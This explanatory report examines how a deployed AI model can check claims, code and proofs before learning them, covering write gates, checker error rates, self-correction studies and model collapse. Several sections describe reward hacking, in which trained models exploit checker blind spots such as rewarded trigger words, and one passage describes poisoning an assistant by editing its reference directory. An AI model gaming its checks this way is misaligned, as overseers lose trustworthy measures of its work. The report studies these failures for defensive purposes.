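# Checking before learning: tests, proof checkers and retrieval as conditions for what a deployed AI model may learn

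## What it means to check something before learning it

Continual learning means letting an AI model keep changing after its developers have released it. Many deployed language models have fixed parameters, so their knowledge becomes outdated after release. A model that learned from its users, from documents and from its own work could stay current, but it could also pick up falsehoods from all three. One proposed remedy is to let the model learn only what an independent check has confirmed. The check might be a set of tests for a program, a proof checker for mathematics, or a search for a source that states a factual claim.

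Suppose a city runs an assistant that answers residents' questions. A resident writes that the housing office has moved from Mill Street to Station Road, but the assistant's year-old training data puts it on Mill Street. The resident may be right, may have confused two offices, or may want to send people to the wrong address, and the message reads the same in each case. If the assistant ignores the message and the resident is right, people keep going to the wrong building. If the assistant learns the claim unchecked, anyone who can talk to it can change what it tells everyone else. Metales and Grabenheinrich (2026) have this kind of public-sector assistant in mind in *Surprise Alone Learns Lies*, where they treat learning as a decision, with each claim having to pass a check first.

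### Where a write can land

In this report, a *write* is any lasting change to what a model will use later. *GDPevo* (2026), a benchmark for agents that improve with experience, treats an agent's output y as a draw from P(y | C, θ), where θ is the model's parameters, or weights, and C is everything in the context that conditions its behaviour. A write can change θ, through further training, or the lasting parts of C, which include stored notes and libraries of skills. A note might read "Housing office: Station Road since March". A skill is a reusable procedure, often a program, such as one that books an appointment at the office. Voyager, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft, keeps a library of such programs.

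A wrong note is the easiest of these to remove, because an operator can find the entry and delete it. *Selective Memory for Artificial Intelligence* (Zahn and Chana, 2026) gives this as a main reason for keeping knowledge in separate records, each with its source attached. A bad skill is harder to remove if other skills call it. Weights have no entry to delete, and recent experiments suggest that an error in them is hard to remove by any method.

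O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, trained a small model on twenty invented facts, one after another. When every write repeated a single statement, the finished model answered 1 percent of questions about the earlier facts correctly. When every write used 24 varied examples, it answered 46 percent correctly. Each write can therefore damage facts learned in earlier writes, though some trace of them may remain. In 54 cases the model failed every question about a fact, but in the median case the fact's statement still kept 69 percent of the boost in likelihood that training had given it. O'Neill and colleagues note that they did not show anyone could recover the fact from that trace.

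Overwriting a fact has a similar problem, because an edit can suppress the old fact without erasing it. ROME and MEMIT are two widely used methods for editing a single fact by changing a small set of weights. In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) trained one mask that switches off a fraction of the edited weights, usually under 10 percent. The mask restored the model's preference for the original fact in 68 to 82 percent of edits outside its training set, depending on the model and the method. If corrections work the same way, an assistant whose operator has edited out a false address still has that address stored in its weights.

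Unlearning tries to remove the influence of chosen training data. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that on a benchmark of news articles, "unlearned" models kept about 13 percent of the target knowledge before 4-bit compression and about 54 percent after it. This compression is a routine step that rounds a model's weights so that it needs less memory. The paper proposes a training method that narrows the gap.

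All of these models had 8 billion parameters or fewer, so the exact numbers may not hold for the largest systems. An operator can also restore a saved copy of the weights from before the bad write, but the model then loses everything it has learned since. Still, the case for checking first is strongest for changes to the weights, because a claim accepted there can affect every later answer and there is no dependable way to remove it.

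### The write gate

A *candidate* is one item proposed for learning, such as a claim, a program, a proof, a note or a record of a completed task. A *write gate* is a rule that determines, before anything is written, whether the system learns a candidate, rejects it or holds it.

In the housing-office case, the system would first turn the resident's message into a claim it can check, such as "The housing office is on Station Road." It then sends this candidate to a *checker* (also called a "verifier" in the literature), which is whatever gives the verdict; here, it is a program that looks up the office in the city's own directory. If the directory gives Station Road, the verdict is a pass and the gate writes the candidate. If the directory gives Mill Street and someone updated it this morning, the verdict is a fail and the gate rejects the candidate. If the directory does not list the office,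 there is no verdict, and the gate holds the candidate out of use until better evidence turns up.

Even a pass shows only that the directory *supports* the claim, meaning that the directory states or implies it, and a directory can be out of date.

Existing systems draw these lines in different places. Zahn and Chana use "write gating" for a score that combines a source's reputation and reliability with the item's novelty. Items that score at or above a threshold enter the active store, and the rest go to an archive from which the system can later promote them. This is a workable form of holding, but the archive can mix claims that good evidence contradicts with claims nobody has looked into, and an operator would want to treat the two differently.

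*ENGRAM* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds a separate check before deletion. After training a model on an agent's stored experience, the system compares the new model working without the stored records to the original model working with them, using test items set aside for the purpose. It deletes the records only if the new model's score meets both a fixed minimum and a set margin relative to the original model's score. The city would keep the note about Station Road until tests showed that the retrained assistant gives the new address without it.

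A small count makes the vocabulary for errors concrete. Take 100 candidates, 70 of them correct and 30 wrong, and suppose the gate treats them like this:

| Verdict and action | Correct | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass, written | 36 | 3 | 39 |
| Fail, rejected | 9 | 12 | 21 |
| No verdict, held | 25 | 15 | 40 |

*Coverage* is the share of candidates for which an external check exists, is practical to run and gives a verdict. Here it is 60 of 100 candidates, or 60 percent, and the other 40 are the *remainder*. Of the 60 candidates that received a verdict, 45 were correct. The checker passed 36 of those 45, so its *true acceptance rate* is 80 percent. It also passed 3 of the 15 wrong candidates, so its *false acceptance rate* is 20 percent.

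The false acceptance rate is different from the share of falsehoods in what the model learns, which here is 3 out of 39, or about 8 percent. That share depends on how many of the candidates are wrong as well as on the checker. If 45 of the 60 candidates had been wrong and 15 correct, the same checker would have passed 9 wrong candidates and 12 correct ones, and 43 percent of what the model learned would have been false.

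### Why the check should come from outside

An *external check* relies on something other than the learning model's own beliefs, such as running code, a proof, a source or an outcome. In the housing office example, the assistant's weights still encode Mill Street, so a check against those weights tends to reject a report of the move even when it is true. Accepting a false claim is a worse failure. When a model proposes its own mistake for learning, a self-check relies on the same weights that produced the mistake. If the check misses it, the next round of training strengthens it. This loop is related to model collapse, in which models degrade by training on model output.

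The best-known early evidence comes from *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023). Huang, Chen and colleagues had models answer a question, review the answer, and answer again using the review, with no outside information. On a sample of 200 grade-school word problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5 percent to 91.5 after one round and to 89.0 after two. On a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.8 percent to 38.1 after one round. When the researchers instead used the true answers to stop the loop as soon as the model was right, GPT-4 rose to 97.5 percent on the word problems and GPT-3.5 to 89.7 on the everyday questions. The models could often produce a better answer on a second try, but they could not tell when they needed one.

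Those models are long out of date, and the results in 2026 are more mixed. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, make the best recent case for self-checks. They tested five newer models on several kinds of task. The clearest gains came on satisfiability puzzles, where the solver must find true-or-false values that make a logical formula true. Claude Haiku 4.5 improved from 75.6 to 93.6 percent on these, and revision made correct answers wrong in at most 2.1 percent of cases for any model. On harder reasoning and expert-knowledge questions, it did so in up to 13.25 percent. The difference makes sense, because the model can check a proposed solution to a satisfiability puzzle against the formula clause by clause, which is closer to running a test than to relying on what it already believes.

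Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, looked at 29 open-weight models and found a less happy average. Automatic revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 model settings on a yes-or-no reading test and in 10 of 28 on grade-school mathematics. Some gains were large, but they hid losses. Llama-3.1-8B gained 25.5 points on the mathematics while turning 19.1 percent of its correct answers into wrong ones. Zhang gives a simple identity for the net effect. If *a* is the initial accuracy, *r* the share of wrong answers that revision repairs and *h* the share of right answers that it breaks, then

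change in accuracy = (1 − *a*) × *r* − *a* × *h*

If 90 percent of a model's initial answers are right, a revision that makes 5 percent of those wrong cancels out the gain from correcting 45 percent of the wrong ones. The same arithmetic applies when a model revises its stored knowledge, so an unreliable self-check can do more damage when more of that knowledge is already right.

Those experiments mostly concern reasoning. For facts, the most direct evidence is *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, May 2026), a study of what the researchers call the generation-verification gap, the difference between how well a model can state a fact and how well it can judge a statement of it. "What is the capital of France?" tests the first, and "Is Paris the capital of France?" tests the second. To control what the models had seen, they invented 150 facts in areas such as medicine and politics,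 each with ten paraphrased training sentences. They trained eight open models on these, two sizes from each of four families, and tested whether each model could produce the right answer, accept it when offered, and refuse a wrong one.

During initial training, verification improved before generation. Davidson and colleagues then trained the models on unrelated facts, which is roughly what a model goes through when it keeps learning. Generation collapsed, while verification declined more slowly and levelled off higher, especially in the larger models and in those that had trained longer on the original facts. So a model may still recognise a fact that it can no longer recall, and a self-check can use that remaining knowledge.

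The last phase bears on the housing office. The researchers rewrote the training sentences so that each fact had a new answer, and trained the models again. The models then stated the new answer, but when asked to verify answers, they accepted both the new one and the old one, since nothing in the new training data showed that the old one was no longer true. An assistant like this would say "Station Road" when asked for the address, but would also agree with a resident who says "Mill Street". If the gate relied on the assistant's own verdict, it could let an outdated claim back in.

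Davidson and colleagues found a weaker form of this confusion in commercial models when they asked about weekly music charts. They also measured ordinary recognition. On basketball scores from around 2013, years before its release, OpenAI's GPT 5.4 stated the right score half the time. As a checker, it accepted 80 percent of correct scores (its true acceptance rate) and 12 percent of wrong ones (its false acceptance rate). More reasoning effort did not meaningfully improve its verification overall.

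A self-check is therefore sometimes useful, because it can catch an arithmetic slip or a broken constraint. It can also flag a claim that conflicts with something the model has learned well, so that the system uses its external checks where they matter. But it cannot supply evidence about events after training. A true report that the office has moved conflicts with the old address just as much as a false one does. Metales and Grabenheinrich found much the same with known facts, where a model's prior beliefs barely separated lies from legitimate updates.

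A second language model used as a checker, called a *judge*, helps less than it might seem to, because it may have been trained on the same text as the learner. Davidson and colleagues compared Google's and OpenAI's models on stock-market data, where each was right more than 90 percent of the time, and found that their errors coincided at more than twice the rate expected by chance. A judge may therefore share the learner's mistake if it answers from memory instead of using outside evidence, such as the city directory.

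### Earlier systems that checked before learning

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes one of the oldest write gates, and the strictest yet described. Its design is for a program that may rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful. The program starts with axioms describing its hardware, environment, initial code and goal. It then searches for a rewrite together with a proof that making the rewrite now yields more expected success than leaving the code alone. When it finds both, it runs the rewrite. As long as the axioms are true, a harmful rewrite cannot be accepted because of a faulty proof.

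Schmidhuber states that the machine must ignore every improvement it cannot prove useful, and for real AI systems that means nearly all of them. For example, whether a new search tool helps a coding agent depends on the model, the tasks and the other tools, and no one knows how to derive the answer from axioms.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced proofs with tests. Their system is a coding agent that edits its own code while the language model inside it stays frozen. The system tests each new version on a coding benchmark and archives any version that compiles and can still edit code. A version's score helps determine how often the system picks it as the parent of further versions. Over 80 rounds, the best score rose from 20.0 to 50.0 percent on SWE-bench, which uses problems from real software projects, and from 14.2 to 30.7 percent on Polyglot, a test in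 several programming languages. Tests can evaluate almost any change to the code, whereas proofs could settle hardly any, but a good score is only evidence of improvement. Zhang and colleagues have to assume that a higher benchmark score means a better self-improver. They also prevented the agent from changing the rules for the archive and for choosing parents. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a later system called Hyperagents makes the modification procedure itself editable, which raises the question of who controls the checks that changes must pass.

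The Never-Ending Language Learner, which a group at Carnegie Mellon University started in 2010, checked candidate facts before adding them to its knowledge base. It collected these candidates from web pages, such as that a certain name refers to a city. It accepted a candidate when one component assigned it very high confidence or several components supported it, and it used rules such as "a city is not a person" to block contradictions. The evidence came from web pages, but the system evaluated it with extractors trained on its own earlier beliefs. After 67 days it held about 242,000 beliefs. The group estimated that 74 percent were correct, and later additions were less accurate than early ones.

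Current practice in training language models comes more directly from expert iteration, a 2017 method from game-playing research. A slow search finds better moves than a neural network picks unaided, the network trains on those moves, and the improved network then guides the next search. In the version for language models, the model writes many solutions, trains on those that pass a check, and repeats the process. STaR, the Self-Taught Reasoner of 2022, applied this to written reasoning. The model produced an explanation and an answer, and trained on the explanation if the answer matched the known one. When the model failed, it was given the right answer and wrote an explanation leading to it. Yang and colleagues place STaR among the methods that write to weights by generating, filtering and learning from a model's own solutions. STaR's filter checks only the final answer, so the model learns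 from faulty reasoning that happens to reach the right answer as well as from sound reasoning.

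## How a checker's mistakes pass into the model

Every practical checker makes mistakes, so a write gate will let some falsehoods through. The harm they do depends on the training method and on whether the checker's mistakes follow a pattern.

### How much of what a model learns is false

Let *p* be the share of true candidates among those that receive a verdict, *T* the checker's true acceptance rate and *F* its false acceptance rate. Of *N* candidates, *pN* are true, and the gate writes *pTN* of them. The other (1 − *p*)*N* are false, and the gate writes (1 − *p*)*FN* of those. Dividing the false items by everything written gives

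share of falsehood = (1 − *p*)*F* / (*pT* + (1 − *p*)*F*)

Suppose the checker passes 90 percent of true candidates and 10 percent of false ones. If 70 percent of the candidates are true, about 4.5 percent of what the model learns is false (0.03 / 0.66). If only 10 percent are true, half of what it learns is false (0.09 / 0.18). The table compares this checker with one that passes 1 percent of false candidates.

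| True candidates | Falsehood learned, *F* = 0.1 | Falsehood learned, *F* = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.2% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 4.5% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 10% | 1.1% |
| 30% | 21% | 2.5% |
| 10% | 50% | 9.1% |

Passing the checker multiplies the odds that an item is false by *F*/*T*, which here is one ninth, whatever mix of items the checker receives. Odds of 3 to 7 become 1 to 21, and odds of 9 to 1 become even. To keep false items to 1 percent of what passes, with *T* at 0.9, *F* must be about 2 percent when 70 percent of candidates are true, and about 0.1 percent when 10 percent are. An operator therefore needs some idea of what people will send the checker before calling it good enough. If a group floods the city's assistant with false reports about the housing office, the false share of what it learns can jump from 1 percent to 50 percent with no change in the checker.

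The formula also applies when a model generates its own candidates, with *p* as its success rate on the problem. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) derives the risk in this form for mathematics and points out a danger in sampling heavily on hard problems. Suppose a model solves a problem in 1 percent of attempts, and the checker passes every right answer and 2 percent of wrong ones. About two thirds of the solutions that pass will be wrong. The chance that at least one solution passes rises from 21 percent with 8 attempts to 95 percent with 100, so heavier sampling brings more of these doubtful solutions into the training set.

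In *The Verifier is the Curriculum*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how much less a model improves when it trains on everything that passed a checker and some of it is wrong. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 1,300 of its own programs and varied only the fraction that were correct, meaning that they passed all the tests. Accuracy on new problems rose by 7.39 percentage points when every program was correct, 3.59 points when half were, and 1.89 points when a quarter were. The gain was almost exactly proportional to the correct share.

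Rejecting correct programs did far less harm than accepting wrong ones. Hiding three quarters of the correct programs for each problem changed the result by 0.03 points, as long as enough remained to fill the training set. Letting in a quarter of false acceptances lowered it by 1.58 points. In this experiment, the wrong programs mostly took up space that correct ones could have filled. A false fact would probably do more harm, because an assistant that learns a wrong address will give it to people.

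### Why reinforcement learning can tolerate a poor checker

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is a standard way to train language models to reason. The model makes several attempts at the same problem, a program gives each attempt a reward of 1 or 0, and training makes the better attempts more likely. In a widely used version called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the score that drives training is

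advantage = (attempt's reward − group's average reward) / group's standard deviation

Attempts that score above the group's average become more likely, and those below it become less likely.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what a faulty checker does to this process. On average, a right attempt earns a reward of *T* and a wrong one earns *F*. The gap between them, *J* = *T* − *F*, is a quantity statisticians call Youden's index. It is 1 for a perfect checker, 0 for one that passes right and wrong answers equally often, and negative for one that favours wrong answers. If *b* is the chance that the model gets a given problem wrong, then in the simplest version of their analysis

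d*b*/d*t* = −*η* (*J*/*σ*) *b*²(1 − *b*)²

where *η* is the size of the training step and *σ* is the standard deviation of the rewards. Since *η*, *σ* and the squared terms are all positive, the sign of *J* sets the direction. Above zero, wrong answers die out. At zero, accuracy only drifts, and below zero, wrong answers take over. A smaller positive *J* slows the process down, so that a checker with *J* = 0.5 needs roughly twice as many steps as a perfect one.

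Rad and colleagues tested this by training a 3-billion-parameter model on about 10,000 Python problems, with eight attempts at each, while flipping the checker's verdicts at random. The model started at about 12.8 percent accuracy on separate validation problems.

| *T* | *F* | *J* | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 16.0% |
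| 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 13.4% |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The row with *F* = 0.7 seems to conflict with the falsehood formula. If the training problems were about as hard as the validation ones, roughly 83 percent of the programs rewarded at the start were wrong, yet the model improved.

The two results fit together because RLVR compares many answers to one problem. If 10 of 100 attempts are right and the checker has *T* = 0.9 and *F* = 0.1, nine right attempts and nine wrong ones pass, so half of the passes are false, as the formula predicts. But the average reward for all 100 attempts is 0.18. Right attempts average 0.9, well above that, and wrong ones average 0.1, below it. The nine wrong attempts that passed push the model in the wrong direction, but the 81 that failed together push it harder the other way. As the model improves, *p* rises and the false share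 of the passes falls.

A write gate that stores whatever passes makes no such comparison. A resident's false report about the housing office arrives once and is checked once. If the directory contains the same mistake, the gate stores the claim, and there are no rejected alternatives to offset the error. Checking the directory again would return the same wrong entry. A positive *J* is therefore a good sign for training on problems a model can attempt many times, but it is little evidence that learning single facts is safe.

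Even within RLVR, *J* doesn't capture every effect of a checker's errors. Of the two checkers with *J* = 0.3, the one that accepted wrong answers did worse. Zhou and colleagues also compared two kinds of error at the same *J* under GRPO. Wrongful rejections produced the stronger training signal, which pushed the model away from programs that had in fact passed.

The claim that noise only slows training also has conditions. The model must sometimes produce a right answer, or training has nothing to reinforce. Many training recipes also penalise a model for moving far from its starting point. Rad and colleagues show that accuracy then settles at a level that depends on *J*, so a noisy checker lowers final accuracy too. Their own runs lasted only two passes through the data, too short to show whether noisy and clean training eventually reach the same accuracy.

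### Random errors and errors a model can learn to trigger

A random error affects right or wrong answers at a fixed rate, regardless of what else they contain. A systematic error depends on some property of the question or the answer, such as its format or a particular word. A model can learn to produce a property that earns a reward, but it can't learn to trigger random errors.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, give the most encouraging evidence on random errors. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 374 short Python problems, reversing all test results for whole groups of attempts at a set rate. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of checker errors, cite this work as showing that training tolerates up to 15 percent flips with losses of at most 2 points. In the paper's current version, average scores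 stayed within 1 point of clean training at every tested rate up to 20 percent and within about 2 points at 30 percent, but dropped substantially from 40 percent.

These are averages over a few runs and 90 validation problems, and the uncertainty is larger than the differences. At 20 percent flips, the plausible range runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. The kind of flip also matters. Flipping a whole group reverses the sign of every advantage in it, so at a flip rate *q* the average signal is 1 − 2*q* times the clean signal, or 60 percent of it at *q* = 0.2. Flipping single attempts changes how the attempts rank within the group. At a rate of 10 percent, the best score was 0.891 with whole-group flips and 0.864 with single-attempt flips, compared with 0.900 with no flips, though the single-attempt figure comes from only two runs.

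Plesner and colleagues drew new flips every time the model met a problem, so a later verdict could correct an earlier one. They note that this does not represent a checker with persistent blind spots. A city directory with an old address, for example, gives the same wrong answer every time.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, studied such blind spots by deliberately adding them to a checker. The models were trained to add and subtract decimals. A program can compute the right answers to these problems, so the researchers could give the checker one fault at a time and still measure true accuracy. The table shows results for two small models, and each row below the first describes a separate training run.

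| Checker's fault | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before any training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| No fault | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Passes half of wrong answers, at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of right answers, at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Passes answers within 10 percent of the truth | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Passes anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Passes anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

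Gupta and Joshi describe the "python" fault as driving accuracy from 85.6 percent to 0.6, but in the original experiment those figures come from two models trained separately from the same starting point of 20.6 percent. The faulty checker prevented nearly all of the learning and lowered the model's accuracy from 20.6 percent to 0.6.

Two rules that each rewarded a single word had very different effects, depending on the answers that came with it. The model rewarded for "Certainly" put it at the start of an answer and then mostly did the arithmetic correctly. The one rewarded for "python" began writing code it could not run, followed by an invented output. Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with "conditional advantage", which is how much better or worse answers containing the trigger word truly are, on average, than the rest of their group. When a trigger was frequent, a positive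 value led to a plateau, since almost every answer earned a reward and little signal remained, while a negative value led to collapse. Triggers that were rare and came with bad answers tended to fade before the model could exploit them. One model that had already been through instruction training never wrote "python", and it learned almost normally.

*T* and *F* therefore depend on both the checker and the candidates it receives. An audit before training may find a low *F* because few answers contain the trigger yet, and training can then push *F* close to 1. A checker with a lower average *F* can also train worse models. When Egashira and colleagues narrowed the checker's tolerance so that it passed wrong answers on only one side of the correct answer, it made fewer false acceptances at the start but trained worse models, probably because it pushed all their errors in one direction.

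Using a correct checker every tenth step mostly repaired the plateaus, but preventing the "python" collapse required one every second step. Even then, the models usually kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct work.

Wrongful rejections did less damage, because a model can often learn to give answers the checker accepts. When the checker rejected every answer in English, the Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese and kept improving. A model can't adapt this way when the checker rejects everything in some field, because no answer in that field earns a reward.

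Gupta and Joshi conclude from their survey that the structure of an error matters more than its rate. This explains much of the apparent disagreement between studies, but there are exceptions. One model they cite, Llama-3.1-8B, collapsed with 30 percent of questions flipped, although *J* was still 0.4. They also cite work by Zhu and Kang that used the model's own wrong answers as reward labels. The model had no trigger to exploit, but its accuracy still fell by 1.5 points when 10 percent of the labels were wrong in this way and by 9.8 points when all of them were. A judge that shares the learner's misconceptions could make errors of this kind. The evidence is also narrow, since 44 of the 46 studies in the survey that train a model use one from the Qwen family.

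People who submit candidates to a write gate can learn what triggers the checker's mistakes too. If anyone can edit the city's directory, someone who wants to mislead the assistant can change an entry and then report the "move". The directory's error rate last month would not predict this.

### What happens over many rounds

A model that keeps learning may train repeatedly on its own output. Without checks, this can lead to model collapse, which *No Model Required* (2026), following work by Shumailov and colleagues, describes as a gradual loss of rare outputs and variety. Sampling alone can start it. If one answer in 1,000 is of some rare kind, a sample of 1,000 answers has a 37 percent chance of containing none. The next model is then trained on no examples of that kind and becomes less likely to produce any. In one experiment in *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning,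 Not Just Answers* (2026), Self-BLEU, a measure of how much a model's outputs resemble each other, rose from 0.32 to 0.64 over repeated training without checks, but only to about 0.40 with a check on the final answer.

A check slows the decay, but each round removes only the errors that the checker can detect and keeps the rest. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) points out that the training signal in such a loop depends only on the checker's verdicts, whether or not they are correct.

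Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, worked out the consequences of this in a simple case, linear regression. The true relationship is *y* = *x*ᵀ*θ*\* + noise, where *x* is a list of inputs and *θ*\* is the list of weights the model must estimate. The first estimate comes from a small set of real data. In every later round, the current model generates new examples, a checker filters them, and the next model trains only on those that pass.

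The checker has its own idea of the weights, *θ*c, which Yi and colleagues call its knowledge center. It passes an example when

|*y* − *x*ᵀ*θ*c| ≤ *r*‖*x*‖ + *σ*c

*y* must lie close enough to the checker's own prediction. A smaller *r* makes the checker stricter, and *σ*c allows for noise. The distance between *θ*c and *θ*\* is the checker's bias.

For example, the true value of a single weight might be 10, while the checker's value is 10.5 and the first model, trained on little data, estimates 8. The model's examples scatter around 8, and the checker accepts mostly those at the upper end, so the next estimate is higher. Over several rounds the estimate gets closer to 10, then rises past it and settles at 10.5.

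The early gain comes from lower variance. An estimate from a small sample is partly due to chance, and the filter removes examples that reflect the largest chance errors. In Yi and colleagues' analysis, one round multiplies the variance part of the squared error by *m*², where *m* is below 1. If *m* = 0.8, 64 percent of it remains. The round also adds sampling error, which shrinks as the number of accepted examples grows, and error from the checker's bias, which does not. The model improves when the reduction in variance is larger than the two added errors combined.

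Over many rounds the bias wins. Yi and colleagues prove that the expected squared distance between the model's weights and *θ*c after *k* rounds is at most

*ρ*²ᵏ × (the initial squared distance) + a sampling term

for some *ρ* between 0 and 1. If *ρ* is 0.9, less than 2 percent of the initial squared distance remains after 20 rounds. The sampling term vanishes if the number of accepted examples keeps growing. A stricter checker gets the model to *θ*c faster, but it does not change the destination. In a 60-round simulation with a biased checker, the estimates settled at the checker's value and not at the true one. With an unbiased checker, they kept approaching the truth.

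Yi and colleagues then tried the same loop on images. They trained a small image generator on 500 handwritten digits, then retrained it for 40 rounds on its own output, keeping only the 10% of images that a second network rated most realistic. The best version scored 21.17 on a standard measure of image quality (lower is better), close to the 17.56 of a generator trained on all 60,000 real images. Retraining without a checker severely degraded the images. The best checker was trained on the 60,000 images, so it added information that the generator lacked. Checkers trained on fewer images gave smaller gains, and with the weakest, the generator stopped improving early or got worse, as the theory predicts.

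The language experiment tests less of the theory. A model with 135 million parameters wrote summaries of news articles, and in each round it trained on the 12.5 percent of its summaries that shared the most words with human-written ones. Scores rose and then levelled off over 15 rounds, while unfiltered training brought no clear gain. This shows that filtering helps, but because the checker had the human-written summaries, the experiment cannot show a model converging on a checker's bias.

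Gains that level off do not prove that a checker is biased, because a model can run out of new things to learn from its own output even when every verdict is right. *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (2026) used an exact checker, and the gains still shrank from the first round to the second, by about three quarters on easier problems and by almost half on harder ones.

Yi and colleagues acknowledge that the linear model assumes one correct set of weights, which may not exist for something like natural language. They also fix the inputs along separate directions so that the mathematics splits into simple parts. Sheen and Zhou (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification*, drop that restriction and draw the inputs at random. A strict enough checker still shrinks the initial error geometrically over repeated rounds. But when training updates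 only some of the weights, strictness can do harm because too few examples pass. Sheen and Zhou's checker is centred on the truth, so their result supports the idea that the model is pulled towards the checker, but it doesn't test what a biased checker would do.

For a deployed assistant, the most important assumptions are that the checker never changes and that no new evidence arrives after the first round. The housing assistant would keep receiving new reports, and city staff may correct the directory every week, which would change what the assistant converges to. The exact convergence result should not be applied to such a system. The model's movement toward the checker's judgments is more believable, since the image experiment shows something similar in a nonlinear model. If the directory keeps the same mistakes and nothing else corrects them, further rounds of checked learning will bring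 the assistant closer to those mistakes.

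## Running tests before learning from code

Code is easier to check externally than most of what a model produces, because a computer can run it and compare the result with what someone wanted. But tests can pass wrong code and fail correct code, and some of these errors have already reached training data.

### From an attempt to a write

Suppose a user reports a bug. A model reads the project's files and submits a patch, which is a set of changes to the code, to fix it. A separate program copies the project into an isolated environment, where a bad patch cannot damage anything else. It then applies the patch and runs tests that the model has not seen. Each test gives the code some input and compares the result with the expected one. If every test passes, the gate accepts the attempt.

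Each task in SWE-bench, the benchmark behind the Darwin Gödel Machine's scores, pairs an issue (a bug report or a request for a change) from an open-source Python project with the change the developers made to resolve it. That change is the *reference fix*, known in the literature as the "gold patch". Some tests fail on the old code and should pass after a correct fix. Others pass both before and after, and are used to catch patches that break something else.

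An attempt that passes the tests can become a training record, and later training teaches the model to imitate the actions that produced the passing code. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model instead receives a reward for passing. An agent with a skill library stores the program itself.

*Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023), the best-known early skill library, used GPT-4 to write short programs that control a Minecraft character. GPT-4 revised each program for up to four rounds, using feedback from the game, such as a missing material, and coding errors from the interpreter. A program entered the library only when a second instance of GPT-4, which saw the task and the character's state, judged the task complete. Without this check, the agent discovered 73 percent fewer kinds of item. The check used no hidden tests, and the second instance sometimes failed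 to recognise spider string, which a dead spider leaves behind, as a sign that the character had won the fight.

Newer skill libraries test skills where possible. In *MUSE-Autoskill* (2026), a skill that fails its tests cannot enter the library, but most skills that consist only of written instructions have no tests. *SKILLFOUNDRY* (2026), a system that builds skill libraries for scientific work, runs every candidate skill before adding it, using synthetic data when live resources are expensive or unavailable. Tests on synthetic data show that a skill accepts its inputs and gives stable outputs, but not that it does the real job. *Authoring Agent Skills* (2026) explains why written skills are harder to test than code. Instructions do nothing until a model reads them, so any test measures the model and the skill together, and a pass with one model may not carry over to another.

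### A learning loop built on execution

*Continuous Learning from Executable Environments* (Schröder, 2026) builds a loop that generates practice tasks, has a model attempt them, trains it on the attempts that execution confirms, and repeats, with each repetition called a generation. Training changes only an adapter, a small set of weights added to a model whose original weights stay fixed, so an operator could undo a bad generation by going back to an earlier adapter. Each new model takes an outside exam, and no stage of the loop reads the exam's tasks or uses its results to choose a model.

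In one version of the loop, a model predicts what programs in Lua, a small programming language, will print. The 4-billion-parameter model wrote programs based on three sections of the Lua manual and predicted each program's output four times. An interpreter then ran the program. If any prediction was wrong, the program and its real output became a training record. Running the program provides the right answer as well as a check on the prediction, so the model can learn from tasks it failed. In every generation, Schröder trained a fresh adapter on all the records so far, and the pool of records doubled each time.

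Four independent runs of this loop raised average accuracy on a private examination of 2,040 questions from 5.05 percent to 13.24 percent over four generations. Neither a person nor a larger model supplied any answers. The first generation added 5.07 points, the second 1.59, the third 1.24 and the fourth 0.28, and the last two gains were too small to distinguish from chance. Much of the total gain came from kinds of program that Schröder had used in earlier examinations. On kinds new to the examination, accuracy rose 3.25 points from 1.38 percent.

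The other version uses Vim, a text editor controlled by typed commands. The environment can only check whether the edited files match the target files, so correct solutions have to come from elsewhere. A 27-billion-parameter teacher model wrote practice tasks from Vim's user manual and produced most of the solutions. The system admitted a task only if its reference solution passed the task's check when run again. When the teacher wrote tasks by going through the manual section by section, 1,026 of 6,705 proposals passed the automatic checks. In an "outcome first" method, the teacher chose the starting and finished files, found a solution, and then wrote the request, which produced 467 tasks from 771 proposals.

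Schröder then trained the 4-billion-parameter model on different sets of records, with three training runs per set, and tested it on 100 hand-written tasks, with four attempts per task.

| Training records | Number (from the teacher) | Passes in 1,200 attempts | Tasks solved at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | none | 0 |
| All verified attempts, section by section | 3,359 (2,699) | 22 | 10 |
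| The same, with requests shuffled | 3,359 (2,699) | 0 | 0 |
| All verified attempts, outcome first | 1,100 (1,014) | 42 | 25 |

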